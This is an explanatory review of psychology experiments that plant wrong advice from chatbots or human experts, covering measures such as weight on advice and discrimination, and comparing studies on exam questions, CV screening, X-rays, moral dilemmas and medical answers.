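# Following Wrong Advice from Chatbots and from Human Experts

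## How experiments with planted wrong advice work

Experiments on wrong advice measure how often people accept an incorrect answer because an adviser gave it. The experimenters arrange for the adviser to give an answer they know is wrong, then record how the participant responds. Psychologists developed the method to study advice between people, and now also use it to study chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in conversation. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. The main question is whether people accept a wrong answer more readily from a chatbot than they would accept the same answer from a human expert. A broader worry is whether people can check a system that can often answer questions they can't. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they are poorly placed to notice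 errors.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave psychology students 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each question had two possible answers, and the students rated their confidence in each choice on a slider from 0 to 100. In the third of the paper's four experiments, the last trial repeated the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 on average). In half of the conditions, the only advice was one line of text in which an LLM assistant named the wrong option as correct, without giving reasons. The student then answered again.

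Seventeen percent of the students who saw only this line ended on the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who chatted for up to five minutes with a language model (GPT-4.5, from early 2025) that could argue for it. The experiment had no human adviser, so it doesn't show whether a physics teacher would have led more or fewer students to the wrong answer.

The wrong option in that line is a planted error, a wrong answer that the experimenters put into the advice on purpose. Experimenters can instead wait for the adviser to make mistakes naturally.

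### First answer, advice, second answer

Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor experiment. The participant is the judge, who answers, receives advice and alone decides whether to change the answer. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) applied the same limit in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, their review of 120 articles on AI advisers. They excluded systems that act on their own unless a person overrides them, because those systems do not leave the decision to the person.

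Researchers need a person's first answer, given before the advice, to tell whether the advice changed it. If someone ends up with the same wrong answer as the AI and no first answer was recorded, the advice may have misled them, or they may have been about to make that mistake anyway. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts only the cases in which the adviser contradicts the person's first answer.

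For numerical answers the usual measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Say someone looks at a photograph, guesses that the man in it weighs 143 pounds, reads the advice "163 pounds" and settles on 152. They have moved 9 of the 20 pounds between their first guess and the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.45. Staying at 143 would give 0, and switching to 163 would give 1. Overshooting the advice or moving away from it gives a value outside that range, which researchers commonly cut back to 1 or 0. If the first guess was 163, there is no value, because the formula would divide by zero.

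A rough standard for the weight on advice is 0.5, because averaging your own guess with the adviser's is generally the most accurate policy when the adviser is one randomly chosen person with no special knowledge. People usually give advice less weight than that. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) puts the typical figure in earlier research at 0.30 to 0.35. The older literature on advice between people is therefore largely about people giving advice too little weight.

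When people choose from fixed options, they can't move partway toward the advice, so researchers use the adoption rate, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the adviser's. Cases in which the adviser agrees with the person's first answer can raise this rate even though no one changed their mind, so the clearest figures come from trials in which the adviser always disagrees.

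Even then, some people would switch without any persuasion because they were guessing. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance level as (1 − c)/2, where c is the slider reading as a fraction, so someone at 0 would switch half the time and someone at 1 would never switch. For the very confident students in the third experiment, the chance level was just under 3%, so 17% is well above it. In the first experiment, the last question was one of those the student was least sure about, and the chance level was about 40%. An adoption rate of 45% would therefore be far above chance in the third experiment but only slightly above it in the first.

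### Why wrong advice needs right advice beside it

People may often follow an adviser's wrong answers because they are bad at spotting that adviser's errors, or because they follow that adviser a lot in general. To tell which, we also need to know how often they follow right advice from the same source. Comparing the two rates gives discrimination, which is how much more often a person follows right advice than wrong advice from that source. The figures below are invented and cover only cases in which the adviser contradicts a person's first answer to a two-option question.

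| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Adviser B | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

People catch fewer of adviser A's errors, but they also take more of A's good advice. An experimenter who planted only errors would miss the second difference. They would see people follow 70% of A's wrong advice against 25% of the other adviser's, and report that people are nearly three times as gullible towards A.

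Which pattern serves people better depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If half of the contradicting advice is right, people answer correctly 60% of the time with A and 75% with B. If nine-tenths of it is right, A rises to 84% and B stays at 75%. The two patterns do equally well when three-quarters of the contradicting advice is right. People who carelessly trust a very good adviser can therefore do better than people who carefully scrutinize its advice, if only correct answers count.

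Real data can look worse than either row. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier, an older kind of AI, that was right 86% of the time. There was no human adviser. In the group that received advice without explanations, people who were wrong at first switched to the classifier's correct answer 29.6% of the time. People who were right at first kept their answer against its incorrect advice 71.9% of the time, which Schemmer and colleagues interpret as a considerable ability to recognise wrong advice. That interpretation is hard to accept, because people still followed incorrect advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they followed correct advice. Discrimination was only about 1.5 percentage points. These participants mostly kept their first answer whether the classifier's advice was right or wrong.

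Studies that report one overall score can make the same mistake. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) avoids it. The paper reports that adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but that the effect on following the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. It warns readers not to interpret the gain as better detection of errors.

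### When following wrong advice is reasonable

It is tempting to treat every accepted planted error as a lapse of judgment. A little probability shows why that is too quick.

Take a question with two possible answers and a person who is 60% sure of one of them. An adviser whom the person believes to be right 90% of the time picks the other. Assume that the two judge independently, so that they don't tend to stumble over the same questions. They can disagree in two ways:

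- The person is wrong and the adviser is right: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.
- The person is right and the adviser is wrong: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

When they disagree, the adviser is right with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%, so the person should switch. Switching is still sensible even if the experimenters planted this answer, because the person cannot know that they did.

If the adviser's believed accuracy is 75%, the two products are 0.30 and 0.15, so the adviser has a 67% chance of being right and switching still makes sense. At 50%, the products are 0.20 and 0.30, the adviser's chance drops to 40%, and the person should keep their original answer. For two-option questions, this means a person should switch if the adviser's believed accuracy is higher than their own confidence.

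By this rule, students who gave up an answer they had rated 95 on the slider seem hard to defend. Zero on the slider stands for a coin flip, so 95 means being about 97.5% sure, and only a nearly infallible adviser would justify a switch. But the students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, and in the first two experiments students answered 49% of them correctly, no better than guessing. A student who had known this would have had good reason to defer to almost any competent adviser.

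*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways of judging such decisions. Outcome-graded reliance counts following advice as inappropriate whenever the advice turns out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance counts it as appropriate if the adviser could be expected to do better than the person. In the paper's example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. An uncertain person should follow that AI, and doing so remains a good policy even though the AI will occasionally be wrong.

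*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes accepting everything from a highly accurate system as compliance. It reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell the system's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. Whether one agrees depends partly on the person's role. Someone who only wants correct answers may do best by accepting everything, but someone whose job is to catch the system's errors would catch none that way.

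Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use this to split participants' losses into two parts. They compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who knows how accurate the person and the AI are on each kind of case and always sides with the one more likely to be right. They also imagine a second decision-maker, who sides with the AI exactly as often as the participants did but picks the best cases for doing so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ideal decision-maker would score 90%, the second 84% and the participants 76%. The participants lost six points by following the AI too often or too rarely, and another eight by following it in the wrong cases. Better error-spotting could recover the second loss. Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of the most that combining person and AI could gain over the better of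 the two alone. If the AI alone scores 80% and the person less, that maximum is ten points, and the losses are 0.6 and 0.8.

Overreliance, on this view, means following wrong advice when one's own judgment or a check would have done better, so accepting an error is not enough to show it. The benchmark also affects comparisons between chatbots and experts. Suppose a participant is 80% sure of an answer and thinks a chatbot is right about physics 90% of the time and a physics teacher 75%. By the rule above, this person should switch to the chatbot's answer if it disagrees with theirs, but keep their own if the teacher disagrees. Adopting more of the chatbot's planted errors would then follow from the participant's beliefs about the two advisers, and any criticism would have to be of those beliefs. To show something stronger, an experimenter has to ask participants how accurate they think each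 adviser is, or tell them.

### Chatbot or expert, right or wrong

The ideal experiment randomly gives participants one of four kinds of advice on the same questions: right or wrong advice from a chatbot, or right or wrong advice from a human expert. Each source's discrimination score is the rate at which people follow its right advice minus the rate at which they follow its wrong advice. If people follow both the chatbot's right and wrong answers more often than the expert's, by the same margin, they rely on chatbots more overall. If the chatbot's discrimination score is lower, they are worse at telling when the chatbot is wrong than when the expert is.

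Experiments can compare a chatbot with an expert in two ways. One is to change only the source label, which is what participants are told, truthfully or not, about who gave the advice. Everyone reads the same words, so any difference in how they respond comes from what they assume about chatbots and experts. The other is to change the real author, letting a language model and a person each write or argue in their own way. The advice can then differ in all the ways it would in practice, such as length, speed and fluency, which makes it harder to tell what caused any difference in responses.

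Logg, Minson and Moore's work is the standard example of changing the label on advice. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Half read that the number came from an algorithm that had run calculations on earlier participants' estimates. The other half read that it was the average of earlier participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The mean weight on advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. Logg and colleagues found the same pattern when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive a stranger would find someone (0.38 against 0.26). They named the effect algorithm appreciation, meaning that people give more weight to the same advice when it is said to come from an algorithm than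 from a person. They also asked researchers in judgment and decision-making to predict the attraction result, and the 119 who gave usable forecasts expected, on average, that people would give more weight to the advice labeled as human.

This evidence has two large gaps on the question of wrong advice from chatbots and experts. First, the "human" advice came from other participants and never from an expert, so the results cannot show how an algorithm fares against a doctor or an engineer. Second, the advice about the weight of the person in the photograph was nearly perfect (the true weight was 164 pounds), and people who relied on it more became more accurate. Algorithm appreciation in that experiment therefore helped, or at least did no harm. The algorithm was also an average of guesses, and the experiment took place years before people could argue with a chatbot.

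Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to avoid or discount algorithmic advice, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed this in 2015 and made the term popular. The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake.

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues changed the real author instead. Some participants chatted with GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and others with a fellow participant who had been told to argue for an assigned answer, so the human was again not an expert. The instructions called both "an advisor", but the model's messages were about four times as long as the people's, and 94% of those who talked to the model recognised it as an AI. Changing the author without giving a label may therefore also change who participants think is advising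 them. Separating the effects of author and label requires crossing them, so that some people read a chatbot's words under an expert's name and others read an expert's words under a chatbot's.

### Planting errors and telling people afterwards

Natural errors are real, but they are hard to use in experiments. A good adviser makes few of them, tends to make them on hard questions, and will not make the same ones as the adviser it is being compared with. To get enough errors, Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that half of the advice shown was wrong, although the classifier was right 86% of the time. It can also be unclear whether advice was wrong at all. In their last experiment, Logg and colleagues gave participants a forecasting tournament's estimate of a 12% chance that a Western country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. The sanctions came on 29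 December, but one case cannot show whether 12% was a bad estimate or a fair estimate of an unlikely event that happened. Planting an error in a question with a known answer avoids this difficulty and lets experimenters attribute the identical mistake to a chatbot and an expert.

These experiments require deception, because they couldn't measure how people respond to wrong advice if participants knew which answers were falsified. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, which the University of Virginia reproduces in its research guidance, permits deception only where the study's value justifies it and no method without deception would work. Researchers must explain the deception afterwards, preferably as soon as the participant has finished, and let participants withdraw their data. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* says the university's ethics board can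 approve such studies only if they carry no more than minimal risk, and encourages researchers to consider warning participants in advance.

Jones and colleagues mentioned in their consent form that some deception was necessary, and afterwards they gave each student the correct answers to all the questions. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a more thorough correction. After a model had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that the model had deceived them and gave them a second conversation in which it corrected every false claim.

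These safeguards alter what the experiments measure. A consent form that mentions deception, or an instruction to think critically because the adviser may be wrong (Jones and colleagues used both), probably makes people more suspicious than they are at home. Other features make people more likely to accept the advice. The rule about minimal risk keeps the stakes low, so participants lose little by going along. Jones and colleagues also forbade students to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so, which removed the check that most people would try first. Nobody knows how far these influences cancel out, so an adoption rate from the laboratory is a poor estimate of how often people accept wrong answers in daily life. Comparisons between two advisers under the same conditions are more reliable.

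The errors themselves may also be unusual, because a language model told to defend a wrong answer is doing something different from a model that has made a mistake. Jones and colleagues note that their model could answer the questions correctly when asked to, and they dropped six questions from the last experiment because those were the ones on which it most often gave in to the participant. Planted errors are also far more frequent than real ones. A participant who reasonably believes that chatbots usually get physics questions right will score badly at first when the chatbot is wrong half the time.

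*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that judge-advisor measures fit ordinary chatbot use poorly. People often ask before they have formed a view, ask again, and keep one part of a reply while ignoring another, so there may be no first answer to compare with the last. The paper proposes tracking how a person's draft changes over a conversation and whether the person opens the sources. It still recommends controlled studies with planted errors to test whether people can tell a correct answer from a merely fluent one.

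## The same wrong answer labelled as a chatbot's or an expert's

Several experiments have kept the advice the same and changed only the source label, but none of the main ones fully tests whether people are more likely to follow the same wrong answer from a chatbot or from an expert. One compares a chatbot with an expert but includes no deliberate errors, and in another, which does include them, the human adviser is not an expert.

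### Exam answers from an "AI chatbot" or an "expert"

Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, had 118 Berkeley undergraduates, most of them business students, answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects. For each question, they divided their confidence among four options, read advice, and divided it again. They then saw the correct answer. The advice always came from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, but 56 students were told it came from an "AI chatbot" and 62 were told it came from an "expert". Slightly more than half of each group also saw the model's written reasoning. Zhang did not add errors, because 36% of GPT-3.5's answers were already wrong.

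Zhang measured weight on advice as the share of a student's doubt about the adviser's answer that the advice removed. A student who goes from 20% to 60% sure of that answer loses 40 of 80 points of doubt, a weight of 0.5. Without the written reasoning, the average weight was about 0.33 under the chatbot label and 0.30 under the expert label. The coefficient for the expert label was −0.027 (standard error 0.059), with a 95% interval from 0.14 in the chatbot's favour to 0.09 in the expert's. This interval only just excludes a preference for the chatbot as large as the 0.15 that Logg and colleagues found for an algorithm over other participants, and it includes one of 0.10.

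The experiment was too small to show whether the label made a difference. Zhang calculated that detecting a difference as large as the one in the sample would take 412 participants, about four times as many as took part. By the usual formula, though, 412 is the number needed under each label, so the total would be over 800. Zhang concedes that "expert" was a vague description. One student wrote that they had pictured a different professor for each question, but others may have imagined someone less impressive.

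Students gave right advice only 0.013 more weight than wrong advice (standard error 0.015) in a regression that controlled for the label, the reasoning, familiarity with the topic and past use of chatbots. Zhang's measure of weight hid part of the difference. Students often leaned towards the correct option before they saw any advice, so right advice had less doubt left to remove. Suppose a student always ends up 80% sure of whatever the adviser picks. The advice gets a weight of 0.5 if the student was 60% sure of that option beforehand, but 0.75 if the student was 20% sure. Wrong advice then seems to carry more weight, although the student ends up equally sure either way.

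When Zhang controlled for initial confidence, the advantage of right advice over wrong advice rose to 0.053 and was clearly significant. Controlling instead for the adviser's accuracy so far gave 0.029. Most of the difference came from students who could read the reasoning. They gave right advice about 0.07 more weight than wrong advice, compared with 0.02 more among students who couldn't read it. These analyses were exploratory, and even 0.07 is a small difference.

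Students under both labels were also poor at judging which advice to reject. When their final estimate gave the adviser's answer a chance of 10% or less, that answer was correct 42% of the time. Those who thought the adviser was a chatbot gave its advice an average weight of 0.37, but would have scored best by giving it the same weight of 0.61 every time. For these students, who got 42% of the questions right on their own, trusting GPT-3.5 too little lowered their scores more than trusting it too much.

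None of Zhang's regressions tests whether the effect of the label differs between right and wrong advice, so the results do not show whether students caught more of the "expert's" errors than of the "chatbot's".

### Planted errors from a colleague or from software

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, varied both the labelled source of the advice and whether it was correct. Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. They had 45 seconds to read each of 16 CVs and decide whether the applicant was suitable. Half of the applicants were. Each CV came with a verdict from an earlier screening, and the researchers made a random quarter of these verdicts wrong.

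The screening was presented to participants as the work of either "Julia Schmid", a colleague who had recently joined the company as a recruiter, or AI-Hire, recruiting software that the company had recently introduced. The human adviser was therefore not an expert, and the AI was not a chatbot.

In Experiment 1a, 370 students judged 68% of the CVs correctly without advice, 73% with correct advice and 58% with incorrect advice. There were only two possible verdicts, so students who received incorrect advice gave the same wrong answer as the adviser 42% of the time. Much of this agreement was not due to the advice, since students without advice got 32% of the CVs wrong. Experiment 1b repeated the study with 242 people who worked in human resources, and their experience did not protect them from incorrect advice. They judged 68% of the CVs correctly without advice, 71% with correct advice and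 56% with incorrect advice.

The published regressions allow a breakdown by label. The percentages below are estimates for a typical participant and CV.

| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI-Hire | 74% | 45% | 29 points |
| Students, colleague | 76% | 38% | 38 points |
| HR employees, AI-Hire | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
| HR employees, colleague | 72% | 42% | 30 points |

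When the advice was wrong, students' odds of a correct decision were 1.35 times as high if it carried the colleague's name rather than the software's (p = .031). When the advice was right, the ratio was only about 1.09. The difference between these two ratios was not significant (interaction odds ratio 0.81, p = .195). By these estimates, students followed the software's wrong advice more often than the colleague's, but not its right advice, so there is no sign that they generally deferred more to the software.

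Cecil and colleagues treat the source effect as minor because it lost significance once they controlled for traits such as attitudes to AI, and because it was not significant among the HR employees (odds ratio 1.14, p = .427). But the two experiments don't really conflict, since the 95% interval for the HR employees runs from about 0.8 to 1.6, which easily includes the students' odds ratio of 1.35. The weighted average of the two is about 1.26, with an interval that barely excludes no effect. People may therefore catch slightly more errors when they think a new colleague made them. One would expect to check a newly hired recruiter's work, so the result is weak evidence about how people treat a recognised expert.

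### Radiologists and visible fractures

Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) did use an expert label in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*. Forty-six lay people looked at X-rays of hands, arms, legs and feet, each with a line of advice such as "AI: Fractured" or "Radiologists: Not fractured", and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The instructions described the radiologists as trained. The researchers deliberately made the advice wrong on 40% of trials. Every participant judged 196 images under each label, for a total of about 18,000 decisions, so the comparison is far more precise than one would expect from 46 people.

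Participants were good at telling right advice from wrong. When the bone was broken, they agreed with right advice 84% of the time and with wrong advice 22% of the time. When it was intact, they agreed with wrong advice only 10% of the time. The label detectably changed agreement only on intact bones, where participants accepted correct "not fractured" advice 92% of the time when it was labelled as a radiologist's and 88% when it was labelled as an AI's. In the best-fitting statistical model, the label's effect was the same for right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that participants caught one source's errors more often than the other's.

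Participants did answer about 47 milliseconds faster when the advice came from radiologists. Van Maanen and colleagues explain this with a model in which people gather evidence until they reach a threshold, and conclude that people set a higher threshold for AI. The radiologist experiment supports this only weakly, since the estimated probability that the AI threshold was higher ranged from 31% to 83%, depending on the kind of decision. An earlier experiment, which used "other participants" instead of radiologists, gave more consistent evidence for a higher threshold but showed no difference in agreement.

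The researchers had deliberately chosen the easiest fractures. A person who can see the break has little need for advice from a radiologist or an AI, so the label can have little effect.

### Why linguists overtook ChatGPT in Osaka

Judging how much of a news article a machine wrote is much harder. In *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers* (2024, revised 2026), Fu and Hanaki asked students at Osaka University to estimate what percentage of each of 30 Japanese articles a human had written. GPT-2, an early language model, had written the rest. The students made an estimate, saw someone else's and then revised their own.

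The advice in this experiment really came from the stated source (GPT-4, other students or 11 university linguists), so the errors were the advisers' own and the experiment did not isolate the effect of the label. The quality of the advice was similar across sources, though. On a scale where always answering "50" would score 0.60, GPT-4 and the students both averaged about 0.72 and the linguists 0.69.

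In the sessions of 2023 and 2024, students gave ChatGPT's advice an average weight of 0.59, against 0.33 for advice from fellow students. In 2025, the researchers added the linguists and ran the ChatGPT condition again. The linguists' advice got an average weight of 0.55, ChatGPT's 0.51 and that of students from earlier sessions 0.32. ChatGPT is ahead of the linguists only if one uses its earlier figure. The comparison within 2025 is fairer, since both groups went through the same procedure in the same year.

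Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text changed over time, but their own survey only weakly supports this. Participants in 2025 used ChatGPT more often, but those who received its advice were not significantly less likely than the earlier group to expect AI to beat humans at the task. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since each group had between 42 and 47 students and the 2025 gap between linguists and ChatGPT was less than 0.05. The reported significance tests also appear to treat each student's 30 or so answers as independent. Otherwise, it is hard to see how a gap of 0.04 between groups this small could produce a p-value of 0.00002. Repeated answers from the same cautious or trusting person carry less information than independent answers would.

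The gap between ChatGPT and fellow students was much larger and appeared in both periods. In the earlier sessions, students shown a poor estimate were less likely to improve their answer if the estimate came from ChatGPT than if it came from another student. When the estimate was good, they were more likely to improve if it came from ChatGPT. This is what one would expect if people rely more on one adviser without being much better at spotting its errors.

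Beliefs about who is good at a task can change the effect of a label. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, showed crowdworkers identical advice, some of it wrong, under an AI or a human label. The human advisers were ordinary people, and the study predates ChatGPT. Participants revised their answers more often after "AI" advice when dating paintings, recognising American cities or guessing people's incomes. "Human" advice had more effect when they were looking for sarcasm in online posts. Most participants thought AI was better than the average person at the first three tasks, and 80% thought people were better at detecting sarcasm.

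Vodrahalli and colleagues told everyone that the adviser was 80% accurate, whichever label they saw. People evidently still applied their own ideas about machines. But among those who changed their answer, the label made little difference to how far they moved. An average weight on advice can hide this, because it mixes people who ignored the advice with people who used it.

### Moral advice with good, missing and absurd reasons

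Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so bad advice here means advice that comes from a poor adviser or gives poor reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday cases, such as one in which someone has agreed to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then learns it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote four sentences in favour of either the selfish or the altruistic choice.

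In the first study, 189 people in the UK read this advice on six dilemmas. Some believed that it came from ChatGPT-4o, others that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The label changed this gap by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that the two advisers were equally persuasive, but the margin of error on those 2 points is roughly 11 either way, almost as large as the effect of the advice. With that much uncertainty, one adviser could still have been considerably more persuasive than the other.

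In the second study, 490 participants first asked "AdviceAI" their own questions. AdviceAI was GPT-4o, instructed to be either helpful or useless. When asked about teammates who don't do their share of the work, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated its advice about 71 points lower on a 100-point scale than the helpful version's. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma, and there was no significant difference in how far they moved people's judgments. Participants seem to have judged this advice without regard to the quality of the earlier answers.

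In the third study, 663 people received selfish advice from the helpful version. Some read plausible reasons for it, some read a bare recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma, and some read absurd reasons, for example that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated if it sold for only $200. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and plausible reasons did not move them significantly more. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way.

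*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. The advice was attributed to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor", and it was no less persuasive without reasons.

Landes and colleagues think people follow a rule of thumb of accepting advice that seems good enough unless something in it is obviously wrong. If so, people would notice something as absurd as a talking laptop but miss an ordinary factual error in confident prose, which is how planted errors usually look. The second and third studies had no human adviser, so nobody knows whether people would accept more or less nonsense from a philosopher with a doctorate than from an AI.

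### Equal uptake or too few participants

An experiment can find no significant effect of the label even when people accept a chatbot's errors more or less often than an expert's. Suppose people adopt 45% of a chatbot's planted errors and 38% of an expert's, the same gap as among Cecil and colleagues' students. If each participant sees one error, an experiment needs about 775 people under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing each person several errors reduces that number, but not proportionally, because some people follow nearly all advice and others almost none.

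By this standard, Zhang's 118 students and the 189 people in the moral advice study are too few to rule out differences that would matter in practice. The X-ray experiment is better evidence of equal uptake, because each participant saw both labels many times. Its weakness is that the errors were easy to see. For hard factual questions that people can't check themselves, it is still unknown how much, if at all, the label affects whether they accept a wrong answer. The existing experiments make a very large difference unlikely. If people accepted nearly everything from one source and little from the other, even Zhang's small sample would have shown it.

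### Trust ratings and actual answers

People's opinions of an adviser do not always predict how much its advice influences them. In the first moral advice study, participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100), yet the text influenced them by a similar amount under either name. Cecil and colleagues' participants rated wrong advice lower than right advice on average, which suggests that they noticed some of the errors. But when students followed wrong advice, they rated it about as highly as the right advice they had followed.

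Labels often change people's ratings, including in studies that don't measure whether they change decisions. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people trusted comments more when they were labelled as written by a human than by AI. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that the same AI-style advice got higher quality ratings with an "Expert" label than with none. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, however, people making sports assessments felt slightly more confident after seeing information labelled as AI than as expert.

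People's preferences can also change once they see the advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants preferred the AI in 27% of dilemmas when they chose before reading any advice, but chose the AI's advice in 47% when they could read high-quality advice with its sources named. A survey asking whether people would take ethical advice from a machine would therefore underestimate how often they do.

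The gap can also favour the AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people talked to a real AI or a real person about how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed how much they gave.

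## Written answers rated without knowing who wrote them

Chatbots and professionals write differently, and an experiment that changes only the source label can't capture that difference. Some researchers have therefore shown people real answers from chatbots and human experts, often with the source hidden, and asked whether they would trust the answers or act on them. But when people prefer one source, they may be responding to its content, its style or both.

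### How physicians sorted GPT-3's answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) separated a language model's better answers from its worse ones. They took 150 medical questions, with doctors' replies, from HealthTap, an online health service. GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, answered the same questions. The researchers planted no errors.

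One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate. "Yes" scored 3 points, "maybe" (debatable, or dependent on the situation) scored 2, and "no" (contains inaccurate information) scored 1. Answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy, and the other 44% as low accuracy. An answer with three "maybes" and a "yes" scored 9 and counted as low accuracy, even though no physician had found an error in it. Shekar and colleagues describe the advice in this group as potentially harmful, but they did not ask the physicians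 about harm, only about accuracy, completeness and how definite each answer sounded.

The researchers then picked 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 doctors' answers to show to the public. Each participant read ten.

### Low-accuracy answers beside doctors' answers

In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time for all three kinds of answer. Their confidence averaged nearly 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

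In the second experiment, 96 other people rated the answers without knowing the source. The ratings below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5, except for validity, which was a yes-or-no question.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

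The high-accuracy answers were rated significantly higher than the doctors' answers for validity and trust. The low-accuracy answers did not differ significantly from the high-accuracy answers or the doctors' answers on any of these measures. The published p-values imply a margin of error of about a quarter of a point on the differences in trust, so people may have trusted the low-accuracy answers up to half a point more than the doctors' answers, but hardly any less. They may have noticed some of the difference in quality between GPT-3's better and worse answers, or none of it.

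The results on following advice are harder to interpret because that question began "Imagine you are asking your doctor this question", so some of the willingness to follow GPT-3 may have been willingness to follow a doctor. People's intention to seek medical attention did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer, although Shekar and colleagues warn that low-accuracy answers led people to seek it unnecessarily. Seeing a doctor is also a sensible way to check doubtful advice.

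The doctors' answers were at an obvious disadvantage because some were hastily typed and full of spelling mistakes, and one began by repeating the patient's question. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than either kind of AI answer (3.97 against 4.58 and 4.48). Experts who take more care may do better. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), the human advice on medicines came from a hospital information service where a senior physician approved every reply. Three physicians who didn't know the sources all preferred this advice to ChatGPT-3.5's, and found factual errors more often in the chatbot's. But as physicians, they could also check the content better than Shekar's participants could.

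### The same texts under a doctor's name

The third experiment added labels. At the start, 100 people read that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The researchers assigned these labels at random, so many were false. The table leaves out the "doctor assisted by AI" label, which produced trust ratings close to those for "AI".

| Text and label | Called valid | Trustworthy | Would follow |
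|---|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI text, "Doctor" | 96% | 4.55 | 4.14 |
| High-accuracy AI text, "AI" | 95% | 4.10 | 3.93 |
| Low-accuracy AI text, "Doctor" | 86% | 4.09 | 3.69 |
| Low-accuracy AI text, "AI" | 88% | 3.93 | 3.69 |
| Doctor's text, "Doctor" | 86% | 4.15 | 3.85 |
| Doctor's text, "AI" | 80% | 3.87 | 3.73 |

People trusted high-accuracy AI answers significantly more when the answers were labeled "Doctor". For low-accuracy answers, the label made no significant difference to trust, and people were equally willing, on average, to follow answers labeled "Doctor" and "AI". This result, the study's most direct evidence on the question, gives no sign that people follow the same bad advice more readily from an AI than from an expert.

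Participants also trusted GPT-3's better answers over its worse ones by a wider margin when the answers were labeled "Doctor" (0.46 points) than when they were labeled "AI" (0.17 points). If the effect were real, it would mean people judge a doctor's advice more critically than an AI's. But only about 33 people saw each label, and Shekar and colleagues did not test whether the two margins differed significantly, so chance could easily explain the pattern.

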